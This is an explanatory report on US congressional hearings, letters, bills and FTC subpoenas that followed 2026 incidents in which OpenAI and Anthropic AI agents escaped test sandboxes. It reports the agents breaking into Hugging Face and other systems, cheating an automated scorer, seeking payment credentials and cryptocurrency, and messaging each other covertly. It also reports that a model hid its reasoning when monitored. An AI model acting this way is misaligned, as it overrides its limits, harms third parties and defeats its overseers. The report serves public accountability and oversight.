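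OpenAI conceded that it was "past time" to set standards for disclosing such incidents. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* reported that the company promised a framework "in upcoming weeks" and said it was working with dozens of regulators around the world. OpenAI did not name the regulators, and it is unclear whether it has since published the framework. The company told Reuters in a September 9 statement that a broader review of its agents' activity had so far found nothing matching the Hugging Face incident in severity or scale. It did not answer Reuters' questions about how many sites its agents had used.

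### Blumenthal's letter

Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026), a Connecticut Democrat, sent Altman seven questions on September 9 and asked for answers by September 24. He cited the wiki discoveries and a September 3 New York Times report on the METR and Redwood investigation. According to Blumenthal, the Times had reported that OpenAI dictated the terms, provided data on only one week and limited other access.

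The investigators' report largely supports the claim about the single week. The word "dictated" is harder to assess, because the investigators said they had agreed on their seven research questions with OpenAI. Blumenthal asked whether OpenAI had refused any of the investigators' requests and whether it had given them data on the German wiki. The answers would help show whether OpenAI restricted the investigation or both sides accepted a modest one.

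He wrote as though the wiki activity and the Hugging Face attack were parts of one "rogue operation". The researchers thought different groups of agents were responsible, since the wiki agents had permission to use the web and the others had escaped from a sandbox. But in both cases, agents found a way to communicate when OpenAI had not meant them to, and the company took a long time to understand what was happening.

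Blumenthal repeated some of the House Democrats' requests, such as the one for a list of all incidents in which agents had escaped containment. He asked more specific questions about the wiki, because the researchers suspected that OpenAI had noticed the activity by June and cut off access. He also asked when OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which advises its board, had learned of the breaches, and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. The House Democrats had asked about rules for informing company leadership, but not about this committee.

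His questions about GPT-6 Astra mattered most for the future. OpenAI released the model on September 3 and disclosed that it was "less monitorable" than its predecessors. According to Blumenthal, it also showed signs of concealing its reasoning when it knew it was being monitored. Three days before the release, OpenAI had told the House Democrats that it would watch its systems more closely, a plan that depended heavily on reading the systems' reasoning. Blumenthal asked why OpenAI had released Astra anyway and how it had assessed the effect of the model's technical design on oversight. It is also unclear whether OpenAI answered him.

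### The main questions after the September disclosures

In the table, "to the lawmakers" covers the companies' August letters and the public reports that OpenAI cited in its letter. "Elsewhere" covers other public statements, including Anthropic's posts of July 30 and August 31. On self-improving AI, OpenAI and Anthropic had each described only the rules they wanted for everyone. OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements, Rozen reported for Reuters.

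| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Will the company publish the logs? | Open | Partly answered elsewhere: one transcript |
| When did the incidents happen, and when did the company notice? | Answered to the lawmakers for Hugging Face | Partly answered to the lawmakers; January incident added elsewhere |
| Had anyone warned the company? | Partly answered to the lawmakers: missed internal signs; earlier warnings open | Partly answered elsewhere: milder behaviour already known; specific warnings open |
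| Had anyone or anything disconnected monitoring in earlier tests? | Open | Question limited to the models; answered elsewhere for the four incidents: no sign of evasion |
| How many unauthorised actions occurred in the past year? | Open; outsiders found more | Open |
| Has the company found every comparable incident? | Open; review continuing in September | Answered elsewhere: search of 481 million transcripts |
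| What were the prompts and scoring rules? | Partly answered to the lawmakers: described, not released | Partly answered elsewhere: prompts described |
| Did the models really believe they were in a simulation? (question 16) | Not asked | Answered elsewhere, with some uncertainty |
| How did Claude try to get money? | Not asked | Answered elsewhere: payment credentials and cryptocurrency |
| What happened to the stolen data and credentials? | Partly answered to the lawmakers: where they went; retention open | Partly answered elsewhere: what the models took; retention open |
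| How had the company classified the models under its Preparedness Framework? | Open | Not asked |
| Which government agencies did the company inform about the July disclosures? | Open | Open |
| What has the company changed? | Answered to the lawmakers | Answered elsewhere |
| Will it guarantee no repeat, or hold back on self-improving AI until it can? | Open | Open |

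## The Senate hearing and the Federal Trade Commission's demands

Casar and Blumenthal were in the minority and could do little more than request information. On September 9, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chaired a Senate subcommittee, opened an investigation into OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face incident. He sent Altman 16 questions and gave him until October 1 to answer, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*.

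Hawley wrote that the findings of OpenAI's own investigation had prompted his. He called it "reckless" that the company had not acted more drastically once its researchers knew about the agents' behaviour, and complained of important redactions, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). CyberScoop reported that he also asked for detailed internal communications and the reasoning behind OpenAI leaders' decisions. Casar had asked mostly about the models' actions and the safeguards in place, so Hawley's request was better suited to finding out why the staff who saw the warning signs in May and June let the tests continue.

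He accused OpenAI of giving the outside investigators so little that they had "limited visibility into the circumstances leading to the attack and its aftermath". This is a fair description, since the investigation's agreed period ended on July 13. OpenAI responded that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, much as it had told the House Democrats. It is unclear whether OpenAI ever answered the 16 questions.

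### Altman's absence from the hearing

Hawley's Subcommittee on Disaster Management, District of Columbia, and Census held a hearing on September 30, the day before that deadline. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs (2026) listed it as *Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks*. Hawley said Altman had declined his invitation.

An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company had received the invitation on Friday, five days before the hearing, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The spokesperson also said OpenAI had held "dozens of meetings in recent weeks" with members of both parties in both chambers and looked forward to working with Hawley on legislation.

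Five days is short notice for a chief executive, but that doesn't explain why nobody else from OpenAI testified. The private meetings are a poor substitute for testimony because the public can't hear what the company says, and a senator can't hold it to an answer that only a few colleagues heard.

Altman was free to decline because an invitation has no legal force. Hawley was much better placed than Casar to seek a subpoena, but it is unclear whether he considered one. It is also unclear whether he invited Amodei, though he had less reason to because his investigation was about OpenAI.

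The incidents also came up elsewhere in the Senate. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on AI and telecommunications networks in July, Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason for the federal government to lead the testing of advanced models. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders held a private briefing for colleagues that included three researchers but no company executives, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. It is unclear whether Altman or Amodei discussed the incidents at any other Senate hearing by December 5.

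### What the witnesses added

Five outsiders testified under oath instead. None could speak for OpenAI or Anthropic, so they could not provide most of the information missing from the companies' written answers. Their testimony was more useful for judging whether the companies' remedies would work.

Chris Painter of METR mostly repeated the findings of its joint investigation with Redwood Research. According to Liu, Painter testified that the break-in at Hugging Face "was actually just an offshoot of this much more ambitious goal". That goal was to cheat on the tests without being caught.

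Painter (2026) argued in his written statement, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, that policymakers need reliable information about what people have observed AI systems do. According to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026), he called for more public disclosure of both incidents and the abilities of the most advanced models. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that companies may never report many of the incidents.

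Kim had good reason to worry, because Axios had reported days earlier that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of potential security incidents, some of them previously undisclosed (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). Many of these may turn out to be trivial or false alarms. But neither company had given the House Democrats the annual count they wanted, so nobody in Congress could tell how many were serious.

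#### Whether people can still read the models' reasoning

Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. He told the senators that researchers already see "scheming", in which a model knowingly deceives people while pursuing another goal. The Hugging Face agents are an imperfect example because they were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer.

Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked Hobbhahn how far AI systems were from communicating in a form people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn answered, explaining that researchers studying an OpenAI model the year before had seen reasoning that was partly not in English and that people could not fully understand. He said researchers had no reliable technical solution, and that training more models to interpret such reasoning seemed "very brittle".

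This seriously challenged OpenAI's plan to monitor its models through their reasoning traces. However, Hobbhahn said when unreadable reasoning first appeared but little about how common it had become. The Hugging Face agents' reasoning was still readable enough for the outside investigators to quote. Hobbhahn recommended keeping reasoning readable and conducting independent evaluations throughout a model's development and during internal use. Such evaluations might have covered the unmonitored ExploitGym runs.

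#### Automated research and attacks on utilities

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads a small research nonprofit called the AI Futures Project, used to forecast the future of AI at OpenAI. He told the subcommittee that he resigned partly because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. In his opening statement, published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he said OpenAI and Anthropic planned to reach superintelligence by automating AI research. He put the chance that they would succeed by the end of 2028 at about 50%.

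Kokotajlo argued that a company with automated research would run groups of agents hundreds of times larger than the thousand or so that called themselves the "Swarm" in the Hugging Face incident. People would oversee the work much as a board of directors oversees a company, relying on explanations written by AI. The 50% figure is only an informed guess, but his concern about oversight doesn't depend on that date, because OpenAI had already failed to keep up with a much smaller group. His concern also made the House Democrats' unanswered question about self-improving AI more pressing.

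Kurt Gaudette, a senior vice president at the industrial cybersecurity firm Dragos, described a different danger, in which a person uses AI to attack infrastructure. In an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, an AI system pointed the attacker towards the network that controls the utility's equipment and quickly tried thousands of password combinations. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Gaudette said AI was speeding up such attacks and making them easier, without necessarily inventing new methods.

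He also warned that many small and midsize American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks properly. Like some of Claude's victims, a small utility might not notice an accidental break-in by an agent that had escaped from a test, and would then depend on the AI company to discover it and notify the utility.

### The dispute over liability

Hawley wanted AI companies to pay for the damage their agents cause. "If you break it, you pay for it," he told the hearing. The day before, he had announced a bill that would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. He said it would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to companies or users who deploy an agent to commit crimes.

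Krishnan described Hawley as pushing for strict liability, but the bill Hawley announced seems narrower. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it was careful. Recklessness usually means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, and the injured party has to prove it. In the Hugging Face case, that proof would probably depend on what OpenAI's staff knew when they let the evaluation continue after the June 27 alert. Much of the evidence is in records OpenAI hasn't published, although a court could order it to hand them over in a lawsuit.

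Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that victims could already sue under state negligence and product-liability law, and he pointed to federal and state laws against unfair or deceptive practices. But he preferred new legislation, telling Liu that existing law would produce "a lot of confusing case law". He urged Congress to consider strict liability when agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. As far as anyone has disclosed, the July incidents caused none of these harms, so a law limited to them would not have covered the incidents.

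Ohm was more doubtful about criminal law, because some hacking offences require proof of intent and lawmakers wrote them with people in mind. Hawley's criminal provision could face the same problem, since a rule about deploying agents to commit crimes probably would not apply to a test that went wrong.

A court may settle some of these questions before Congress does. On September 29, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public-interest law group, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under California's computer-access law. The group wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing other people's systems without permission, and is not asking for damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the breach was serious.

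The Democrats on the subcommittee focused more on preventing harm through mandatory safety standards and reviews. Kim argued that Congress could not rely on the companies' voluntary commitments. AI executives had signed one such set of safety commitments at the White House the day before, which President Trump called "morally binding". Walker noted that the companies had agreed to rules similar to what they were already doing.

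Blumenthal urged support for another of Hawley's bills, which he had co-sponsored. It would require the Department of Energy to set up a programme to test advanced AI and assess risks such as loss of control. Testing could catch a dangerous model before it hurts anyone, whereas liability works mainly by making companies fear paying damages later. Testing would complement liability well, especially since outsiders can't sue over an incident they never hear about.

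### Whether stricter rules would help China

Most of Hawley's fellow Republicans on the subcommittee were closer to Trump's position that regulation could cause the United States to lose its lead. Rick Scott of Florida said the country had to stay competitive in AI because the Chinese Communist Party "wants to destroy our way of life". Joni Ernst of Iowa supported stronger safeguards but opposed a halt, saying, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause."

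The disagreement did not follow party lines exactly. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, also worried that slowing development would put the United States at a disadvantage if China did not accept similar limits. But Gallego found it implausible that China's government, which severely restricts the internet and social media, would let rogue agents "go crazy" in its own economy.

Gallego had a point about rogue agents, since the Chinese government has obvious reasons to want control over them. But it could restrict what agents do and still develop more capable models as fast as it can, which is what worried Peters and Ernst. Their argument is strongest against a pause and much weaker against incident reporting, which Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, asked the witnesses about. A company can report a break-in and publish a redacted log without slowing its research much.

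### The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects consumers from unfair or deceptive business practices. On the day of the hearing, an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over potential safety risks from their products. Walker reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI's July 21 disclosure.

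On October 14, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic each a civil investigative demand, a type of subpoena used to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. Each demand was more than 50 pages long, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The FTC asked for marketing materials and for documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. An agency spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas the next day but declined to comment further, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

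The requests for marketing materials suggest how the FTC might turn the incidents into a consumer protection case. A company may have deceived customers if it advertised its products as safe or well controlled while its own records showed otherwise, even though a break-in during an internal test is not in itself a deception of customers.

#### What the FTC can compel and publish

Under the Federal Trade Commission Act, the agency can use these demands to obtain documents, written answers and sworn testimony. If a company refuses, the FTC can ask a federal court to order it to comply, so a valid demand is binding, unlike the August 10 letters. The incident logs would fit under documents about security incidents, but Curi's source only outlined the demands, and it is unclear whether the FTC asked for the logs specifically.

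The public may never see what the companies give the FTC. The law generally keeps such material confidential and exempts it from freedom-of-information requests, and the FTC takes testimony in private. Some of the material could become public if the agency sues or announces a settlement, but the agency can also close an investigation without publishing the evidence.

An exception allows the FTC to give confidential material to a congressional committee after notifying the company that supplied it. A committee could therefore ask the FTC for the logs, but Casar could not rely on that exception when he wrote to the companies on his own.

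#### The demand for testimony

On October 26, the FTC sent demands for Anthropic executives to testify, an agency spokesperson told Curi (2026) in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The spokesperson said people at other AI companies had also received demands, but did not name the companies. It is unclear whether Amodei was among the executives. If he was, he would answer the FTC's investigators behind closed doors, not in public as Casar wanted.

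After the October 14 subpoenas, an OpenAI spokesperson told Axios, "We will engage constructively with the FTC." Stanciuc (2026) notes in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* that reports of the subpoenas contained no statement from Anthropic.

As it prepared to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models. It also said it expected to remain the target of disproportionate government scrutiny. Companies selling shares have to warn investors about risks like these, so the warnings do little to answer the FTC's concerns.

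Curi suggested that the demand for testimony appeared to confirm Anthropic's warning about disproportionate scrutiny, but the evidence for this is thin. OpenAI had received a subpoena on the same day, and people at other companies also had to testify. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, was not neutral about the industry. He had accused AI firms of trying to frighten Americans into supporting rules that would protect the leading companies from smaller competitors. But that accusation applied to OpenAI at least as much as to Anthropic, since OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national rules.

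Ferguson also co-chaired Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a new government group that in early October told AI companies to report incidents to the government immediately and fix them, but did not require them to tell the public. This gave the companies a clear instruction on reporting to government, which the House Democrats had struggled to get answers about.

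## Whether House committees heard Altman or Amodei

As of December 5, 2026, neither Altman nor Amodei appears to have testified to a House committee about the incidents. House members had asked for a private briefing first and for public testimony ten days later. Public testimony by either man would have been national news, and no report of it has surfaced, so it very likely did not happen. Private meetings are harder to rule out because committees and companies often keep them quiet.

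### The request for a briefing

The first request came on July 31, when Andy Ogles of Tennessee, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez of Illinois, its senior Democrat, asked Altman for a briefing on the Hugging Face incident. In their letter (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), they expressed concern that OpenAI's models had overcome its controls and that the company had "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time". They also mentioned the safety filters that had hampered Hugging Face's investigation.

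The letter is short and fairly friendly, and has no numbered questions, deadline or request for logs. The House Homeland Security Committee's announcement three days later, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026), added that Ogles and Ramirez wanted the briefing as soon as possible. They did not mention Anthropic, which had disclosed its own break-ins the day before they wrote.

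Ogles had more influence over OpenAI than Casar did because he ran the subcommittee's hearings, and a company that refused him a private briefing risked being publicly invited to a hearing. It is unclear whether the briefing took place or who would have attended. By late September OpenAI said it had held "dozens of meetings" with members of both parties, which may well have included one with the subcommittee.

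### The letter to Speaker Johnson

On August 10, Ramirez and Casar led 17 other Democrats in asking Speaker Mike Johnson to "immediately schedule open hearings" where the chief executives of the largest American AI companies would testify under oath. MeriTalk, a publication that covers government technology, reported that they had asked for Altman and Amodei. The letter, which Casar's office published, discusses the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic but does not name either man, and its wording would also cover companies such as Google and Meta.

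The lawmakers wanted to know what had caused the incidents, whether the companies had been negligent, and what regulation would prevent a repeat. They also asked for testimony from independent experts and raised the threat of mass unemployment from AI. Including unemployment probably made the letter more appealing to some Democrats, but it would have made a hearing less focused, since each member would have had only five minutes and an executive could have spent much of the session on the economy.

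Nineteen members signed the call for hearings, fewer than signed the written questions to the companies that day. The letter to OpenAI had 29 signatories. Doris Matsui, who had led both letters to the companies with Casar, is not among the signatories listed in the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (2026).

Committee chairs schedule House hearings, so several Republican chairs could have invited Altman or Amodei themselves. The letter asked Speaker Mike Johnson to work with the chairs. He has a lot of influence over committees, but The Next Web slightly exaggerated it in the headline "Only Mike Johnson can make it happen."

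#### Johnson's position

Johnson does not seem to have answered in public. His spokesman did not respond to MeriTalk's requests for comment that week.

Given his earlier remarks, Speaker Johnson was unlikely to agree to Casar's request for a public hearing. According to MeriTalk, he wanted the United States to win the AI race and Congress to set safeguards "without smothering the whole marketplace with red tape". In June, before Casar's request, he had met privately with Altman, who was in Washington to urge Congress to pay for AI testing instead of requiring companies to get approval for their models. The Next Web reported that Johnson called the meeting very good and productive and favoured a light-touch framework to prevent some of the possible harms.

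On September 29, the day before the Senate hearing that Altman declined to attend, Johnson appeared at the White House with President Trump and executives including Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Johnson promised "steady hands" but did not pledge legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

#### The White House

Trump's position was similar to Johnson's. The Next Web reported that Trump wanted guardrails but worried that too much action would hold back American companies competing with China. MeriTalk was more critical, writing that he and his top aides had "largely dismissed" the possible negative consequences of AI.

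Trump's administration had paid some attention to the danger before July. In early June, Trump signed an executive order for a classified process to measure AI models' hacking abilities and for voluntary early government access to the most advanced models. Ogles described the order at a hearing two days later, according to the transcript Hendrix published as *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (2026). After OpenAI's disclosure, a White House official said Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had received a briefing and was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026).

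The order covered what models can do, not whether a company can contain them during its own tests. The government would not have learned from early access to a finished model that in May agents were leaving notes for one another on OpenAI's package server.

### Earlier hearings and briefings

The House Homeland Security Committee had tried to question Amodei before. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that Chinese state hackers had used its coding tool, Claude Code, in a broad espionage campaign. Later that month, the committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino of New York, wrote to Amodei and the heads of Google Cloud and the security company Quantum Xchange, asking them to testify on December 17, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack*. Ogles co-signed the letters.

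The House Homeland Security Committee's public notice, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), was less specific. It describes a request for "representatives from each company", which allowed for substitutes. Two subcommittees jointly held the hearing, titled *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*. Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who led the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities. Google sent Royal Hansen, a security executive, whose testimony the committee quoted in *Homeland Republicans Examine Ways to Combat Emerging Cyber Threats* (2025).

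Graham therefore testified for Anthropic at the hearing instead of Amodei, and may have been the better witness on technical questions. A committee investigating the 2026 incidents would likewise learn more about the missed alerts from the staff who handled them than from Altman. But Casar wanted commitments as well as facts, and a chief executive is much better placed to commit a company to publishing its logs or delaying its next training run.

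#### The private briefings of April 2026

In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the committee's staff separate classified briefings on their new models' hacking abilities. Axios reported the briefings in *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*, citing a committee aide. Anthropic had held back its Mythos Preview model from public release because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and OpenAI was releasing its GPT-5.4-Cyber model in stages. The briefings also covered a White House memo accusing China of copying American models on an industrial scale.

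These meetings were fairly routine. Anthropic said it regularly briefed congressional staff, and OpenAI said it had held several such briefings with House and Senate committees that week. Garbarino had also been hosting private roundtables with technology executives. The companies' leaders may therefore have spoken privately to House members about the July incidents, though that would not have given Casar and Ramirez the public record they wanted.

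#### The hearing of June 4

Ogles's subcommittee held a public hearing on AI and cybersecurity on June 4, seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure. Four witnesses testified under oath: Sandra Joyce of Google, Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, the security entrepreneur Jack Cable and Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group. OpenAI and Anthropic were represented only indirectly, through Meserole, whose organisation includes both among its six member companies.

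According to the transcript that Hendrix published, Meserole told the subcommittee that the latest models' hacking abilities were in line with forecasts made more than a year earlier and should not have surprised anyone. He also said that established controls such as "continuous monitoring" still applied to AI.

By then OpenAI's agents had been using their message board for three weeks, and one of the company's teams had already seen signs of trouble. Committee members could have asked an OpenAI witness whether the company followed the monitoring practices Meserole recommended. The witness might not have known about the message board, but preparing for sworn testimony gives a company good reason to ask its staff about such things.

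### What House committees did after the incidents

House committees had little time for hearings before the election. By mid-October, Congress was out of session until after the vote, according to *What Companies Need to Know to Prepare for the Next Congress* (2026) by WilmerHale, a law firm that advises companies facing congressional investigations. WilmerHale added that committee staff were still working and that companies could expect final requests for documents or testimony.

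The calendar only partly explains the absence. According to Legis1, a legislative news service, the Energy and Commerce Committee planned to examine twelve bills on September 1, including one on open-source AI. Hawley also held his Senate hearing that month.

House members were discussing the break-ins again by early December, apparently at a hearing. On December 2, CyberScoop's Derek Johnson (2026) reported in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that Democrats were signalling plans to investigate AI companies and impose new security rules because of the hacks. Republicans complained that the federal government was not enforcing existing laws. The headline and summary focus on the two parties, which suggests that neither Altman nor Amodei had just testified.

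Ogles's subcommittee has scheduled another hearing for December 10, on encryption and the country's readiness for a major AI incident. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Not If, But When* lists four witnesses, none of whom works for OpenAI or Anthropic. They come from the security firms Dragos and Armadin, an industry coalition and the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the AI companies.

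Republican committee leaders were willing to question a chief executive about another matter. The House Intelligence, Foreign Affairs and China committees scheduled a transcribed interview with Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the AI chipmaker, for December 1, amid questions about the company's compliance with export controls. According to Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, a House Intelligence spokesperson said that Huang's reinstatement as chief executive in November changed nothing about the interview. Transcribed interviews normally take place in private, so this was less than Casar had asked for. Still, many House Republicans evidently considered advanced chips reaching China serious enough to put pressure on a powerful technology executive.

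### Two bills in committee

Some House Republicans wanted new rules after the Hugging Face incident. On July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, members of both parties introduced two bills on advanced AI. The timing was partly coincidental, since lawmakers had already been circulating a draft of one of them.

#### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would let the secretary of homeland security order them to do so. Developers would also have to report incidents and preserve the records. Lieu's office argued in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the government lacked clear authority to issue such orders, noting that the Commerce Department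 had needed an export law to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 over their hacking abilities.

The bill would apply to companies with at least $500 million in related revenue the previous year and to models that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, according to PRIA's *AI Kill Switch Act*, a summary from a service that tracks legislation. A company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. It could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and later go to court.

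A shutdown order would have come too late in the Hugging Face incident, though the bill's supporters presented the bill as an answer to it. OpenAI stopped the evaluations on July 19, a day before it linked its agents to the break-in, and the government could hardly have ordered the company to stop an attack that neither had identified.

It is also unclear how many of the July incidents the bill would cover. According to PRIA, a major incident outside testing counts if it causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage, and nobody has disclosed harm on that scale. Reuters described a separate "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action its developer did not intend. That fits the Hugging Face incident much better. If the bill extends to models still in testing, its rules on records and reporting would be its most useful parts. Companies would have to report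 covered incidents within 15 days, and the government could subpoena documents and testimony. However, the bill would keep non-public material confidential, so Casar might still be unable to publish the logs.

#### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with two more members from each party. It would require the largest AI developers to publish or maintain several safety documents, report serious incidents and undergo independent audits by firms that the Commerce Department accredits. It would also set one national standard for this oversight, replacing what the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte called a patchwork of state regulations in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

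Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and one of the sponsors, argued that OpenAI's break-out was "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Her view was close to Casar's, but she and her co-sponsors wanted to make disclosure a standing legal duty rather than question executives about past incidents. A reporting requirement would probably have done more than a single hearing to reveal the wiki activity that OpenAI kept quiet, because lawmakers did not know enough in August to ask about it. But it would have worked only if its definition of a serious incident covered such activity.

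#### Where the bills stood

Neither bill seems to have got far. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), showed no further action by September 9. In late October the AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee and had not received a vote. It had gained 12 cosponsors, including two Republicans (Moran and Anna Paulina Luna of Florida).

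Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless they become law first. Their sponsors could reintroduce them in the next Congress, when Lieu and Trahan would be in the majority.

### After the November election

Democrats won control of the House and the Senate on November 3. By mid-November they had 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). When the new Congress convenes on January 3, Democrats will take over as chairs of the House committees and will be able to call hearings and choose most of the witnesses.

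Subpoenas will take slightly longer, because committees first have to organise and adopt their rules. *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, expected them early in 2027 and noted that incoming chairs could already send letters and ask companies to preserve records. Preservation requests are useful here because much of what Congress still wants to know is in logs that only the companies hold.

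Casar sits on the Oversight Committee but will have no subpoena power of his own after the election, so he will need the support of its incoming chairman, Robert Garcia of California, or of another chair. Garcia's full statement on election night was "Lawyer up." Jamie Raskin of Maryland, who is in line to chair the Judiciary Committee, has been meeting Democratic leaders to divide up the investigations and expects to spend November and December setting priorities for public hearings. Neither Garcia nor Raskin signed the August letter to Johnson. Ramirez did, and if she remains her party's senior member on the cybersecurity subcommittee, she would be the natural choice to replace Ogles as its chair.

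#### What a subpoena could achieve

With a House majority, Democrats could vote to hold an executive in contempt without Republican support. But Trump's Justice Department could decline to prosecute, and a civil lawsuit could take years. Morrison Foerster called enforcement "challenging" and expected committees to settle most disputes by negotiation. A negotiated deal over the incident logs could give committee staff redacted copies or supervised access, which would be more than Casar got by letter.

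A Democratic chair could also ask the Federal Trade Commission for material it has collected from OpenAI and Anthropic. The new committees will be able to compare any testimony with what the companies wrote in August. WilmerHale advised its clients to check that their voluntary commitments match what they tell Congress and regulators. Anthropic, for example, would have to explain whether, when it told the House Democrats that the earliest incident was in April, it already knew that its search had missed some runs.

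#### Plans for investigations

Democrats have said clearly that they will investigate AI companies but have been less specific about whom they will call. WilmerHale expected lawmakers to focus on how developers test their models before release and monitor them afterwards. In *After the Election* (2026), the firm also warned that several committees might pursue the same company at once. Law firms have a commercial interest in making investigations sound alarming, but Garcia's statement and CyberScoop's December 2 report are consistent with WilmerHale's forecast.

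No committee is known to have set a date for Altman or Amodei to testify, and the incidents will have to compete with Nvidia for attention. Hendrix and Jackson track Democrats' and Republicans' announced plans, and all four of their entries for November 23 concern Nvidia. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrats' choice for next Speaker, promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of the company and the Commerce Department.

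Toh (2026) recommends that the government examine "systemic failures" with a view to regulation, in the summary of *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, a brief from the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute. For these incidents, that would favour starting with the logs, then interviewing the responders at OpenAI and the staff at Anthropic and Irregular who set up the tests. Altman and Amodei could come last, when committee members would know enough to notice an incomplete answer.
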